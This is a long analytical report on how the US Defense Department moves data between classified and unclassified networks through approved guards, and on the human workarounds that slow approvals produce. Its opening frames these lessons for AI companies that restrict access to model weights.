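# Friction in US military cross-domain transfer, the workarounds it produces, and what this means for AI labs

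## Separate networks and how data moves between them

The United States Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025, keeps information at different classification levels on separate computer networks. Data may cross between them only through devices and procedures that the department has approved. This protects secrets but slows ordinary work. A planner at a Secret computer who wants to send one unclassified paragraph to a colleague on an unclassified network cannot simply email it. People in that position have turned to discs, retyping, special permissions and private messaging accounts. Their experience is relevant to AI companies, because a company that restricts access to its models' weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) creates a similar boundary for staff who also have deadlines.

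The main defense networks are NIPRNet, which carries unclassified data; SIPRNet, which carries data up to Secret; and JWICS, which carries Top Secret intelligence. Each is a security domain, meaning a network or system that one authority runs at one classification level under one set of access rules. There are many smaller domains. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Defense Department briefing (Adam, 2024), lists the Secret networks that the United States shares with coalition partners and even the data bus inside a vehicle.

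The military uses separate networks, rather than one network with different permissions, partly because of a rule that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked out for the US Air Force in the 1970s. A user at a lower level may not read information at a higher one ("no read up"), and a program running at a higher level may not write to a lower one ("no write down"). The ban on writing down stops a cleared person, or malicious software running under that person's account, from copying secrets to a place where uncleared people can read them. *Should the U.S. Navy Adopt a True Multi-Level Security Environment?* (Mannix, 2020), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, explains why ordinary office computers cannot enforce this rule. Windows decides access by who the user is and does not recognize classification labels, and neither Microsoft Office nor Adobe's products support the enforced labeling that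 the rule needs. Separate networks solve the problem crudely. Everything on SIPRNet sits on a Secret system, where a person without the clearance has no account.

The crude solution of separating networks keeps information secure on one network, but the people who need it to make a decision are on another. CSIAC, a Defense Department information center for cybersecurity, calls this problem "information isolation."

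### Three kinds of cross-domain solution

A cross-domain solution (CDS) is an approved device or system that lets data move between security domains or lets a user view more than one of them. Unlike a CDS, a firewall usually sits between networks at the same security level and needs no special government authorization.

An access CDS lets a user view several domains from one desk without moving data between them. Keystrokes and mouse movements travel down to the less classified system, and a picture of its screen travels back up. According to Adam, the department has deployed more of these than any other kind of CDS. They reduce the number of computers a user needs, but they can't transfer a file from one domain to another.

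A transfer cross-domain solution (CDS) moves data between domains in one direction or both. It is usually a guard, which checks each item against release rules before passing it on. Most of the friction and workarounds involve transfers.

A multilevel CDS stores data of several classifications in one system, labels every item, and shows each user only what that user's clearance and need to know allow. In principle, this would remove much of the transfer problem. Mannix found that the obstacle is software, because a true multilevel system needs custom applications that respect labels, somebody has to build and maintain them, and the system has to be retested after every change. Meanwhile, the military has been moving away from custom software toward commercial products.

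The direction of a transfer matters as much as the type of device. A high-to-low transfer, such as from SIPRNet to NIPRNet, risks disclosure and goes against "no write down", so a trusted person or machine has to confirm that the item contains nothing above the level of its destination. A low-to-high transfer breaks neither half of the Bell-LaPadula rule, since moving an unclassified document onto a Secret network discloses nothing. Security staff worry instead that the document will bring malicious content with it.

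People have also moved data by hand, without a CDS. In *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, Mohseni (2025) wrote that moving data between unclassified and classified systems had for years often required "sneaker-net", which means burning a disc and walking it across. Mohseni works for the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's shared networking.

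### One file, from a Secret workstation to an unclassified inbox

Suppose a logistics officer on SIPRNet has written a delivery schedule that contains nothing classified, and a trucking contractor needs it at an unclassified address. The officer's unit has a guard. CSIAC describes one such guard, ISSE, which the Air Force Research Laboratory developed. Its ancestor went into service in 1988 to distribute threat updates for US air forces in Europe. Other guards have different parts but follow a similar sequence.

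The officer begins with the marking. The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), which governs these connections, requires correct classification markings on anything that crosses. Before marking the schedule "unclassified", the officer has to be sure that no line taken from a Secret source is still classified.

The file format can also be an obstacle, because a guard passes only the kinds of data its owners have configured it to accept. ISSE could handle more than 140 file types, including Office documents, images, video and chat, but files of 2 gigabytes or more required an add-on that cuts them into pieces and reassembles them on the other side. If the officer's planning software saves in its own format, the officer has to export the schedule to one the guard accepts, and may lose formulas or links.

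The file next goes to a proxy server on the Secret side, which feeds the guard. Automated filters scan for viruses and malicious code, check the file type and digital signature, and search the text for words that should not leave the network. The trade term for these, which Mannix uses, is "dirty words". A commercial program inspects Microsoft Office files separately. The unit that hosts the guard sets the criteria, so two units with the same equipment can reject files at quite different rates. When a filter flags a file, the guard immediately moves it from the queue to a reviewer's inbox.

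Some files must be reviewed by a person even if they pass every filter. In what the Department of Defense calls reliable human review, someone who knows the subject matter opens a file bound for a lower domain and checks that it meets the release policy. The instruction requires this review where the particular device's limits call for it. A unit can configure ISSE to require one or two reviewers. Mannix gives a good reason why software has not replaced them, which is that facts that are harmless individually can be Secret in aggregate. For example, the arrival time of a single truck tells an adversary very little, but the arrival times of all the trucks may show when a brigade intends to move. A filter that checks for dirty words will not catch this.

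After approval, the guard releases the file to a second proxy server on the unclassified side, which delivers it to the contractor. If the file carried a higher label, an authorized person or system has to change the label, a step called regrading. The system logs the transfer throughout. Department policy requires an audit trail that leads back to the originator, and an optional ISSE tool collects the records in near-real time and can alert an administrator.

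The transfer system itself causes very little of the delay. In a 2014 exercise in Norway, ISSE passed twelve channels of live video between an unclassified network and a coalition network with a lag of under half a second. Files are held up while the user converts them and while they sit in the reviewer's inbox, where the time depends on who is on duty, how many other files are there and whether the unit requires a second review. A rejected file goes back to its author, who may have to guess which word caused the problem. ISSE's developers evidently wanted to fix this, since they offered another optional tool that shows authors what the filters flag so they can correct the file before submitting it.

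Uncertainty about how long a transfer will take may be worse for users than the average wait. An officer can plan around a transfer known to take two hours, but will look for another route for urgent matters if it could take anywhere from a minute to a day. In the cases that follow, "transfer friction" means the combination of delay, effort, cost and uncertainty.

### An organization that has no connection

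The logistics officer already had a guard. An organization without one has to request it, and Mannix describes the chain of approval for systems up to ordinary Top Secret. The organization first goes to its cross-domain support element, the office that handles such requests for its military service or agency. That office documents the need, or may conclude that there is none, and checks whether a shared enterprise service could meet it, since department policy prefers those to a new device. The Cross Domain Technical Advisory Board (CDTAB) then reviews the alternatives and the technical risk and makes a recommendation to an accreditation working group, the DSAWG. The CDTAB reviews the documents at the end of each step of the process, and after several steps the DSAWG must approve before the next can begin. The organization's own authorizing official must also accept the risk of operating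 the system. The department's Information Security Risk Management Committee (ISRMC) makes the final decision on whether the two domains may connect, though it may delegate that decision to the DSAWG. Mannix concludes that these layers "can slow CDS adoption", which seems an understatement, and notes that the parallel process for intelligence compartments and special access programs appeared, on a cursory reading, to involve fewer rounds of review. Mannix relied on policy documents and conversations with specialists and did not time the steps, but complaints about waiting times were already on record in 2008.

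The services add conditions of their own. The U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) calls for the request to be signed by a colonel, or a civilian of equal grade, with authority to commit the money. The unit may not buy the equipment until the department has approved it, and it needs one authorization to operate the device and another to connect it. An approval lasts at most three years and must be revalidated every year. If an organization must have a new product built, Adam advises it to expect two to five years and a cost in the millions of dollars. These rules exist partly because a badly configured guard endangers everyone on the networks it joins, including people who will never use it, so the requesting unit's commander should not decide alone whether the risk is worth taking. But the requesting unit gets most of the benefit and bears all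 of the delay.

### Exceptions, habits and violations

In this report, a workaround is any way of getting the work done other than the designed route. The term covers very different kinds of conduct, so it helps to sort them by who has permitted them.

Some workarounds are authorized exceptions, several of which appear in the same Department of Defense instruction that sets up the approval chain. A component that cannot use any device on the approved list may ask for a letter of exception, with a justification and normally a plan for moving to an approved product. In an emergency, the DSAWG's chair can grant an interim approval within 24 to 48 hours, after which the request joins the normal process. An authorizing official may also permit designated people to carry data across on removable media. STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2025), a copy of a DISA checklist item, describes the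 same arrangement on SIPRNet, where drives for removable media stay disabled unless the local official approves their use.

The Defense Department treats carrying data by hand as a risky exception. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at defense contractors, has managers sign a *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* (2020). They acknowledge that moving information from a classified to an unclassified environment raises the risk of compromise, and promise to have staff do it "only when absolutely necessary". Carrying data by hand is not quick either. An older Defense Security Service procedure, *Trusted Download*, requires a trained subject-matter expert to check the output, and to read at least a fifth of it for large printed products. Someone who finds the guard too slow may therefore find an approved disc no faster.

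Tolerated habits are harder to define. Nobody has approved the practice, or somebody approved it long ago for rare use and it has since become routine. Everyone in the office knows about it, and no supervisor stops it. Swivel-chair transfer, in which a person reads data on one network's screen and retypes it on another's, often belongs here, and so may some of the disc burning that Mohseni describes. Many of those discs were probably fully authorized. Still, a DISA employee could publicly call the practice cumbersome without hinting that it was misconduct, which suggests it was at least tolerated.

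Violations are acts that a rule forbids and nobody has excused. The Department of Defense evidently expects some, because its instruction sets out what to do when someone finds a CDS "operating without approval": notify the chain of command at once, decide whether to disconnect it, and report it as an actual or potential compromise. Sending classified material through a personal account is also a violation and can lead to prosecution.

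The same technique can be an exception, a habit or a violation. A sergeant who burns a disc with a signed authorization is using an exception. If the authorization lapsed last year and the whole section still burns discs, that is a habit, and if the commander has banned discs, it is a violation. The time saved and the risk of disclosure may be the same in all three cases. People also move from one class to another without noticing much, which is one reason granting many exceptions can weaken a rule even when each exception was sensible.

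The classes leave very different traces, which is the main difficulty with the evidence. An exception produces a letter or a form, but a habit leaves almost no record until somebody chooses to describe it, and people choose when to do that. Mohseni's remark about discs, for example, appears in an announcement of the service meant to replace them, when DISA had good reason to stress how tiresome the old method was. A violation enters the record only if an inspection, a log or a leak exposes it, or if the person responsible admits it. DISA keeps an inventory of the CDSs in operation or under review, but a unit that runs one without permission is very unlikely to register it.

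Nobody can therefore tell from the recorded cases how common workarounds are. More reports in a given year could mean more violations or only better monitoring. The known cases probably overrepresent workarounds that went wrong or involved someone prominent. For example, a clerk who retyped coordinates from one screen to another every night for a year without a mistake would not appear in any incident report.

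## Hundreds of separately built transfer systems and the effort to cut them

An organization that needs a CDS today normally chooses one from a central list of approved products. In the 1990s and early 2000s, it was more likely to build its own or pay a contractor to do so. In a 1997 memorandum to the military departments and defense agencies, *Secret and Below Interoperability (SABI)*, Assistant Secretary of Defense Emmett Paige wrote that critical missions had "driven many organizations to interconnect" Secret and unclassified systems. Such a unit had one kind of message to move, so its contractor could write a filter for exactly that message, and neither had much reason to make the filter useful to anyone else.

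Mark Morrison, the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information assurance officer, said in Government Computer News' roundtable *Protecting and sharing data* (2007) that the old systems "all built and maintained their own cross-domain interfaces." Bryan Topscher of Boeing, which sells a guard, said in Defense One's *Cross-domain office aims for secure data sharing* that agencies also kept separate lists of the products they had approved. An officer looking for an existing device would therefore have seen mainly what their own agency had approved, even if another agency had already solved the same problem.

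All these devices needed testing. *Security Test and Evaluation of Cross Domain Systems* (Loughry, 2014), an Oxford thesis, distinguishes certifiers, who test a newly developed product, from accreditors, who test each newly installed system. Both act for the owners of the data, who tend to distrust one another, other networks, their own users and the developers. The testing can take years and cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of pounds. If twenty units each build their own guard instead of installing the same one, the testers have twenty products to examine rather than one, in addition to the twenty installations.

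By the mid-2000s so many home-built devices had entered the Department of Defense's certification process that applicants waited one to two years for approval to operate. Even after approval, the device often didn't meet the need that had prompted the request. These estimates are officials' impressions rather than measured averages, and they come from the office the department set up to fix the problem, which had reason to make the old system look bad. Still, Loughry's findings on the cost of testing make a wait of that length plausible.

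The queue also grew because customers who wanted to share data had no central office to ask for help, and so often commissioned new devices. Borrowing a device from another agency might not have been quicker. In 2007 the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the civilian agencies still tested against three different sets of standards, and some agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), had added their own notes, so one authority's approval might not satisfy another. A program manager who expected a long wait either way would probably have preferred a device designed for the job.

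### A new office and a list of fifteen

Paige had already tried to solve this in a 1997 memorandum, which directed the NSA to publish a list of approved products and configurations for links between Secret and unclassified systems. He gave organizations with unapproved links until the end of fiscal year 1998 to comply. Evidently this did not stop the spread. According to Edward Bryant's trade show remarks, reported in Route Fifty's *CDMO will make you a believer* (2007), a later Pentagon working group got agencies to coordinate somewhat but failed because it lacked high-level authority.

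Bryant was chief technical director of the next attempt, the Unified Cross Domain Management Office. John Grimes and Dale Meyerrose, the chief information officers of the Department of Defense and the intelligence community, founded it in July 2006. They told it to reduce the number of cross-domain mechanisms in operation to 24, which they thought would cover both communities' needs without much duplication. The office started with a staff of five and had to borrow experts from the agencies whose systems it was judging.

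The experts first agreed on a broad definition of a cross-domain mechanism, which included both manual and automatic ways of viewing or moving data between domains. Within three months, they cut a list of more than 800 items to 15 acceptable products. The version of the list that the office released in July 2007 had nine transfer products, six access products and two multilevel systems, with two products counted under both transfer and access.

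Bryant said the staff asked the manager of each existing system what compelling advantage it had over the products already chosen, and left it out if it offered no useful extra function. New products had to meet three conditions: they had to fill a gap, significantly extend what was available, or lower the cost; they had to complete certification testing with no findings of concern; and somebody had to commit to supporting them for at least three years. The support condition excluded devices whose developers had moved on to other work, even if the devices performed well in testing.

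Bryant told his audience that he had "yet to meet a program manager" who could explain in detail what information had to cross a connection and why. He was promoting his office and may have exaggerated, but if he was even partly right, some guards were passing data that nobody had shown a need to pass. He also recalled managers who came forward late and told his staff, "We didn't know you were serious," which was understandable after ten years of lists and working groups.

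The office sorted most of the items that did not make the list into categories such as research projects, products in development, legacy devices and tools, and left them for a later effort. It also drew up a list of products that users would have to replace over the next few years. NIST's glossary entry for *cross domain sunset list* defines such a list as products that nobody may deploy again and that their owners must replace within a set period. A unit with a home-built guard in 2007 could therefore often keep using it for some time. In GCN's *Web extra*, an August 2008 interview with the office's director, Marianne Bailey, the editors explained that system developers would eventually need special permission to use anything that had not made the original list. Such permissions are also workarounds, although authorized ones.

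### What the figure of 800 counted

The cut from 800 to 15 sounds as though the military disconnected almost all its cross-domain links in three months, and the trade press encouraged this reading. GCN reported in 2008 that the number of "approved" entities had fallen from more than 800 to about two dozen over five years, although the office was then only two years old. In 2011 Defense One reported a fall from the same starting figure to about a dozen.

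The 800 were items that people believed to be cross-domain products, but some turned out to be research efforts or supporting tools. Some may not have been devices, since GCN noted that the term also covered procedures for carrying discs between networks. The word "approved" is also misleading, because the office compiled the list partly to find out which products deserved approval.

A product is also different from a connection, because many sites can install the same product. At the 2007 roundtable, an interviewer asked Morrison about the push to reduce numbers. He replied that reducing the number also meant reducing the types, and that in theory there could be as many installations as before. The few published figures for individual products support him. *Cross-domain Transfer* (Gwin and Barrett, 2016) puts the ISSE guard at 160 operational locations at its peak, and BAE Systems has claimed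 more than 700 deployments of its XTS Guard. The BAE figure is a vendor's count of worldwide sales, so it may include customers outside the department. Together, the two products may still have had more installations than the original list had items.

Neither the management office nor the department appears to have published a total of installed connections, so it is impossible to say whether the number rose or fell while the list of products shrank. The office probably didn't have a total in its early years. In the August 2008 interview, two years after the office was founded, Bailey described "deep dives" that her staff had only recently begun, to find every cross-domain system operating in the intelligence community.

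### The security risk of many separate devices

Duplication wasted money, since each organization paid separately to develop, test and support its device. The office's leaders were at least as worried about security. A guard needs regular patches, and its filters need updates to recognize new malicious code. The leaders found that many owners in the field were not doing this maintenance adequately. Owners wanted to share information and had little interest in maintaining a complicated machine. A guard with outdated filters still delivers files, so its users have no reason to complain. In their work on controlling changes to high-assurance systems, Danner, Multeri and Morton likewise found that operators and maintainers had long lacked guidance on managing those changes after a system was approved.

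A neglected guard also endangers the other organizations on the networks it joins, and the danger grows with the number of guards. Suppose, for illustration, that each installation has a 1 percent chance per year of letting through something it should have stopped, and that the failures are independent. With 100 installations, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A shorter product list does not directly reduce the number of installations, so it can lower this risk only by making each one more reliable, for instance because one well-funded team issues patches for all of them.

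A short list also carries a risk, because a flaw in a popular product exposes every site that uses it. I don't expect this risk to outweigh the benefit of better maintenance, but there is no public data to settle the question.

Separate ownership also meant that nobody had a complete record of the connections, so investigators who found a flaw in one filter couldn't identify every other network that relied on it. Because organizations set their own rules, one connection might release a document that another would block. A spy or an impatient employee trying to get data out would need only the most lenient connection they could reach.

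### How far people used the list

In April 2010 Hammersla, the chief operating officer of a company that sold cross-domain products, complained in *Approved tools to share secured information remain underutilized* that agencies were neglecting the list. He asked why they were "still spending millions of dollars to build home grown systems" when certified commercial products were available. He mainly blamed ignorance, writing that a surprising number of federal managers did not know that people could view and transfer classified data securely across networks.

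Hammersla gave no usage figures, and his company stood to gain if agencies stopped building their own systems. His column is therefore weak evidence of how many still built their own, though it would have been an odd complaint to publish if the practice had ended. He also doesn't mention that an agency might have good reason to build a new device if nothing on the list did the job. In March 2007 Bryant acknowledged that none of the approved products handled streaming data, such as live video. The office could have chosen 24 products but stopped at 15, so its target did not keep a video product off the list. Agencies were meanwhile paying for a good deal of research, but the office found that most of the projects aimed at the same five or six of 31 requirements.

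The list also kept changing. Hammersla reprinted the December 2009 version, which again had 15 products. Five of them, including four of the nine that could transfer data, carried a warning. Nobody could deploy those versions after October 1, 2010, and they had to be out of the inventory by the end of October 2012. Since the warning applied to particular versions, some owners perhaps needed only an upgrade. But an organization that had followed the rules and adopted a listed guard in 2009 might have had to plan a replacement, with more testing, a year later.

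### Whether a shorter list made transfers easier

The office expected its list to shorten the wait. It drafted a single approval process for both communities, in which testers would share evidence instead of repeating one another's work, and listed products would move faster. No one seems to have published waiting times from before and after, so any judgment must rest on individual cases and what users said later.

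In one such case, much of the work remained after the organization had a device. The Air Force runs a network that links flight simulators at separate bases so that crews can train together, and it wanted sites at different classification levels to join the same exercise. *Cross Domain Solution Challenges Transitioning From Concept to Operations* (Djahandari, Archer and Danner, 2009) describes the project from the contractor's side. The project took eight years to go from research to daily operation, and by early 2009 it had approval for five sites and three sets of rules.

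Much of the difficulty lay in the rules. Pilots, simulator builders and security staff had to agree on which simulation data the guard would block, pass, or disguise before passing. They wrote the rules in plain English for the approving authority, and programmers then turned them into code. Blocking everything would have been perfectly secure but would have made the training useless. During tests, crews on the less classified side found that they lacked information they needed, because the rules were too broad and the guard was blocking data that posed no security risk.

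Each installation then went through four phases of testing, ending with live exercises across the two domains. The later phases needed separate permission and competed with real training for simulator time. To avoid repeating the whole approval at every base, the team sought a "type accreditation", which covers a standard configuration wherever the Air Force installs it. This helps with the accreditor's half of the work Loughry describes, while a list of approved products helps mainly with the certifier's half.

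Some of the reforms added steps. *CJCSI 6211.02C* (2008), a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, required the headquarters of each service or agency to validate and endorse its units' requests to transfer information across domains. This was a sensible check given Bryant's experience with program managers, but it meant that even units with good reasons for their requests needed another approval.

*Solving the Cross-Domain Conundrum* (Koelsch, 2013) gives a user's view. Koelsch, an Army colonel and student at the Army War College, credited the office with more uniform products at a lower overall cost to the government. He still thought that the services' solutions "never arrive in time to meet near-term requirements" and that staffs wasted countless hours on transfers. He put much of the blame on the people who designed command systems without specifying what data would have to cross between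 domains, which is close to Bryant's complaint in 2007. He wrote that commanders violate policy "in many cases" when the approved route is missing or too slow, and he thought they had no reasonable choice. He cited no incidents or numbers, and the paper gives his own views and not the Army's, so this is one officer's testimony, though it is striking that a serving colonel would defend the practice openly.

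The list outlasted the office, and the Department of Defense later made it the required starting point for any new need. According to CSIAC (2024), a successor office under the NSA, formally established in 2019, manages the list. In 2020, Mannix was still recommending that the department add "fast track" options to its approval process.

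## Shared enterprise services in place of separate transfer systems

The clean-up of 2006 to 2008 left the Department of Defense with fewer products, but an organization that adopted one still had to install it, get it authorized and keep it running. An enterprise cross-domain service moves this work to a central provider, which owns the guards and lets many organizations, called tenants, send data through them.

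DISA runs the department's main shared service, the Cross Domain Enterprise Service. In 2016 DISA described its job as fielding and supporting cross-domain systems for the military services, the defense agencies and the combatant commands (the headquarters that direct military operations). The Defense Intelligence Agency is responsible for shared services on JWICS. Contractors do much of the daily work for DISA. Leidos held the contract from October 2020 to September 2025, according to a notice on BidNet Direct, and Intelligence Community News' *Leidos secures DISA contract* reports a five-year, $35 million award to the company. That averages $7 million a year, which is cheap for a department-wide service if Adam is right that a single new product costs millions. The award probably doesn't cover all of DISA's costs, though.

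DISA's *Defense Information System Network (DISN) Connection Process Guide (CPG)* (2020) distinguishes two classes of service. A general-purpose service is open to every authorized user of the networks it connects and carries many kinds of data. A mission-specific service carries a few kinds of data for one community, such as signals intelligence or maritime operations. A provider may also host a guard meant for a single connection and let other organizations use it if the guard needs little modification.

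### What the provider takes over

The Department of Defense instruction on cross-domain connections, DoDI 8540.01, divides the work between provider and tenant roughly as follows.

| Work | Organization with its own guard | Tenant of an enterprise service |
|---|---|---|
| Buying, housing and maintaining the guard | The organization | The provider |
| Security testing, authorization paperwork and monitoring | The organization | The provider |
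| Patches and responses to vulnerability alerts | The organization | The provider |
| Describing the data, its format and its direction | The organization | The tenant |
| Confirming every year that the need still exists | The organization | The tenant |
| Marking files, and reviewing them by eye where the guard requires it | The organization | The tenant |

The provider of a shared service does the work that many owners of separate guards found expensive or neglected. A small unit no longer needs an administrator who understands the guard, and it doesn't have to worry about aging hardware, which was a serious concern for owners of the ISSE guard. According to CSIAC, a major version of that guard took several years to develop, test and certify, and its operating system ran only on certain hardware, which the manufacturer might soon stop supporting.

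The tenant keeps most of the work that takes up a user's day. The logistics officer would still have to prepare the delivery schedule for the guard and perhaps wait for a reviewer. An enterprise service therefore saves the organization a lot of work but saves the person sending a file much less.

Programs that share transfer equipment may still need their own rules. In a notice to contractors that OrangeSlices AI reprinted, DISA explained that each tenant sending structured files, web-service traffic or streaming data needs some custom work, including a data specification, a filter and an accreditation, and reimburses DISA for it. Transfers through a standard front end, such as the department's enterprise email, need little custom work, and DISA covers them through a network subscription. An ordinary user who wants to email a document across therefore gets a nearly finished service, while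 a program with its own data format still has to pay for a filter, much as it would have in 2005.

### How a tenant joins

On paper, joining a shared service can be easy. DoDI 8540.01 requires no further approval for a new tenant if the service's existing authorization and configuration don't have to change. The tenant's cross-domain support element arranges a service agreement with the provider, and both update their security records to show the new user. A provider that later wants to end the service must give users at least 12 months' notice so they can find another route.

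The procedure in the 2020 connection guide is longer. The request goes from the support element to the technical board, the CDTAB, and then to the DSAWG, as it would for a separate guard. The provider fits the tenant's data flow onto one of its guards only after the DSAWG approves the request. If the flow needs a new filter, the provider must also take it through a risk analysis, a test at the site and another round of approval.

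In June 2019 the department's risk committee, the ISRMC, approved a shortcut called streamlined onboarding, which removes much of this second part. To qualify, a new flow must connect the same two networks, through the same guard, as a flow the boards have already approved. It must also carry the same data types, use the same version of the filter, keep the same logs and pose no higher risk. The provider's support element confirms the match, DISA checks the documents and issues an updated authorization, and the provider switches on the flow. If the filter changes at all, the flow must go back to the boards.

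Even a tenant who qualifies has to get through the first part, where waiting for board meetings can take weeks. Both boards meet once a month, and requests for the technical board are due 14 days before its meeting. If the meetings are 30 days apart, a request that becomes ready on a random day will wait between 14 and 44 days for its first hearing, or 29 on average. Some tenants will wait less, because the staff can hold an electronic vote when they expect no controversy. DISA doesn't say what share of requests are handled by electronic vote, or how long it usually takes to get from first contact to a working connection.

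### Permission to run a separate guard

DoDI 8540.01 makes the enterprise service the default. An organization may consider borrowing another organization's guard, installing its own from the approved list or developing something new "only when an enterprise solution cannot meet" the need. Owners of existing guards must also consider moving to a shared service when a guard comes up for a periodic security review, needs a major upgrade or is added to the list of products due for replacement. Each year, they must also confirm that no shared service can meet the need.

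The instruction dates from May 2015, and its only listed change, in August 2017, was administrative. The chief information officer's online library, now under the U.S. Department of War name, still listed it with the same number and title in July 2026, so the department does not appear to have replaced it. A list of titles would not show whether it had been amended.

Three years of this rule evidently didn't satisfy the department's leaders. In October 2018 the chief information officer and the under secretary for acquisition suspended the purchase and installation of new point CDSs, and anyone who still wanted one had to go through an exemption process. DISA sets out the steps:

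1. The organization fills in a questionnaire about its requirement, and a colonel or civilian of equal grade signs it. The support element reviews and signs it too.
2. The support element sends the questionnaire to the relevant enterprise providers, and each one states whether it can meet the need.
3. If a provider can and the organization agrees to use it, the exemption process ends there. If no provider can, or if the organization turns down an offer, the support element checks the proposed guard against a set of criteria for point systems. The organization has to write a plan to fix any shortfall.
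4. The NSA office that manages the approved list decides whether the case needs an exemption memorandum. If it does, the organization, the support element and the NSA office all sign the memorandum, and so does the head of the military service or agency, at the level of a general, an admiral or a senior executive.
5. The request then goes to the CDTAB and the DSAWG, and in many cases to the ISRMC for the final decision.

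A request that requires the memorandum therefore needs at least six signatures before the first board meets. The guide is also unclear about who can skip the ISRMC. Its main text exempts organizations that no provider could help, but its FAQ exempts only access systems and guards that pose minimal risk to others. An applicant reading both would struggle to predict how long the process would take.

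Another weakness for users is that the guide's step 2 has the provider say whether it can support the requirement but doesn't mention how soon. An organization that gets a yes but expects to wait a year for a filter would have to turn the offer down and defend that choice to the ISRMC. The designers presumably wanted to stop units from using delay as an excuse to keep their own equipment, which is reasonable given how many had done so, but delay is also the main reason users give for going around the approved route.

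Access systems that people use directly at a desk and guards between completely isolated networks do not have to go through the exemption process. The most important exception is for tactical systems, which the guide defines as those working in austere conditions, including combat vehicles, ships and aircraft, or where land-based communications are impossible, unreliable or unlikely to survive. A vehicle that has lost its link cannot use a guard in a distant data center. The support element can classify a system as tactical without asking the providers, but the system must still meet tactical security criteria or have a plan to meet them.

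DoDI 8540.01 lists other needs that a shared service may not fit: exercises, research and testing, modeling and simulation, and data going from a sensor to a weapon. The Air Force's network of flight simulators is one example. Its rules for disguising simulation data would be no use to other tenants, so a central provider would gain little from hosting it. For these users, the reform mostly adds the step of proving that the shared service can't meet their needs before they begin the process everybody used to follow.

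### What consolidation did for one guard

The best published figures on consolidation are for ISSE. When the government accredited it in 1995, each installation handled one method of transfer, such as email or file drop, between two domains. Version 3.4 let several organizations share an installation, and version 3.6.1 let them share it across more than two domains. ISSE went from a peak of 160 locations to 73 systems by September 2015. CSIAC reports that those systems were running 734 "threads", or separate data flows. That is an average of about ten per system.

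The article describes this as "46 percent fewer systems", but a fall from 160 to 73 is 54 percent. The article probably gives the share that remained, since 73 is 46 percent of 160. The two figures also count different things, because 160 is the number of locations and 73 is the number of systems. A location can have several systems, so the real fall may have been larger. Some sites may also have closed or switched to another company's guard, so consolidation may not explain all of it.

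According to the same sentence, the remaining systems carried 298 percent more data. The article gives no earlier volume to check this against. If the figure refers to flows, 734 is 298 percent more than about 184, which is close to the 160 installations of a guard that originally handled one method each. The 298 percent may therefore be growth in connections, mislabeled as data. Even with the errors, far more traffic was going through far fewer machines.

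CSIAC also describes an unnamed customer that replaced 18 point systems at seven sites with three enterprise systems at three sites. The customer needed half as much hardware and spent less on engineering support, licenses, power and administration. Each new system must therefore have used about three times as much hardware as an old one. The article promotes ISSE and gives no dollar figure for the savings, but three sites probably cost less to run than seven.

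After the move, the customer transferred more than a billion files a year, or about 32 a second, so machines must have been generating and checking nearly all of them. The customer upgraded its ISSE software at the same time, and CSIAC credits the faster transfers to the two changes together, so it's impossible to tell from this case how much consolidation alone contributed. The case is also weak evidence about how the logistics officer would fare, because even a three-day delay to one weekly spreadsheet would be hard to notice among a billion automated messages.

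DISA's own monitoring has the same limitation. In 2013 DISA advertised that its service could track the messages, files and bandwidth that each customer used, and report in real time whether each guard and flow was working. These measurements start when a file reaches the service, so they leave out the time the user spent converting it beforehand, as well as every file that somebody retyped or burned to a disc because the official route seemed too much trouble.

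The public evidence for enterprise services covers the number of systems, the amount of hardware and the volume of traffic, along with reports of lower cost. Neither DISA nor the ISSE program appears to have published how long a finished document takes to arrive, how often guards reject files, or whether people use fewer workarounds after their organization becomes a tenant. Rising volume doesn't show that workarounds have declined, because it could come from a new automatic feed rather than from people who have stopped burning discs.

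### Guards as a cloud service

Since 2025 the Army and DISA have turned to commercial cloud companies, which offer transfers between their unclassified and classified clouds as a service. An organization that already keeps its data in such a cloud doesn't need a guard on its premises or a special link to DISA's guard.

The *Army Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy*, a memorandum that U.S. Army chief information officer Leonel Garciga issued on January 31, 2025, makes the Enterprise Cloud Management Agency the only body that may provide cross-domain services to Army organizations. A unit applies to the agency using its template, and a governance committee decides on the request. Garciga can grant a waiver for another service only if the agency has considered the unit's requirements and cannot meet them. If a unit uses another service without a waiver, its network can immediately lose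 its authorization to operate.

The Army's single-provider policy does not cover tactical systems, JWICS, special access programs or guards on a unit's own premises. A brigade with an approved guard in its headquarters can therefore keep it, subject to the department's other rules.

Garciga justified the policy by writing that the Army's cross-domain infrastructure was still "bifurcated and not standardized", and that existing processes had "weakened the Army's ability to quickly approve, deliver and operationalize" enterprise services. He wrote this almost ten years after DoDI 8540.01 had made those services the default and more than six years after the suspension of new point systems. He was criticizing his own service's processes and had little reason to invent the problem, though anyone introducing a new arrangement will tend to be critical of the old one. His policy directly addresses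 the lack of standardization, but it will speed up approval only if the agency and its committee work quickly, and the memorandum sets them no deadline.

DISA's new service is for software developers. In June 2025 Mohseni announced that DISA had received approval to use Amazon Web Services' cross-domain product in Citadel, its development platform. The product connects an unclassified "software factory", shared tools for writing, testing and releasing programs, to a classified one. Developers were a sensible group to start with, because a team that writes code on an unclassified network, where outside tools and libraries are easier to get, has to move every release and urgent patch to the classified side. If each move means burning a disc, the team will probably release less often, and known flaws will stay in the classified version for longer.

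Mohseni calls the new process faster but gives no times for either method and doesn't say how many discs it has replaced. DISA could easily compare disc use before and after the approval, because the same teams were doing the same work and each authorized disc should have left a record. A large drop in disc use would be the first good public evidence that a shared service reduces a workaround. For now, the evidence is an announcement from the office that runs the service, which ends by inviting new customers. The approval also covers only users of DISA's development tools, so it doesn't help an analyst who has a Secret briefing to share.

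### The costs of sharing

CSIAC considers shared failure the main disadvantage of an enterprise system, since one breakdown affects many organizations, but a minor concern. Simple arithmetic partly supports that view. Suppose every guard is out of service 1 percent of the time. If each of ISSE's 734 flows had its own guard, about seven flows would be down at any given moment. The average is the same if the flows share 73 guards, because each flow still depends on one guard. A provider with full-time administrators should have fewer breakdowns than a unit where someone runs the guard on top of two other duties, so the average tenant will probably have less downtime.

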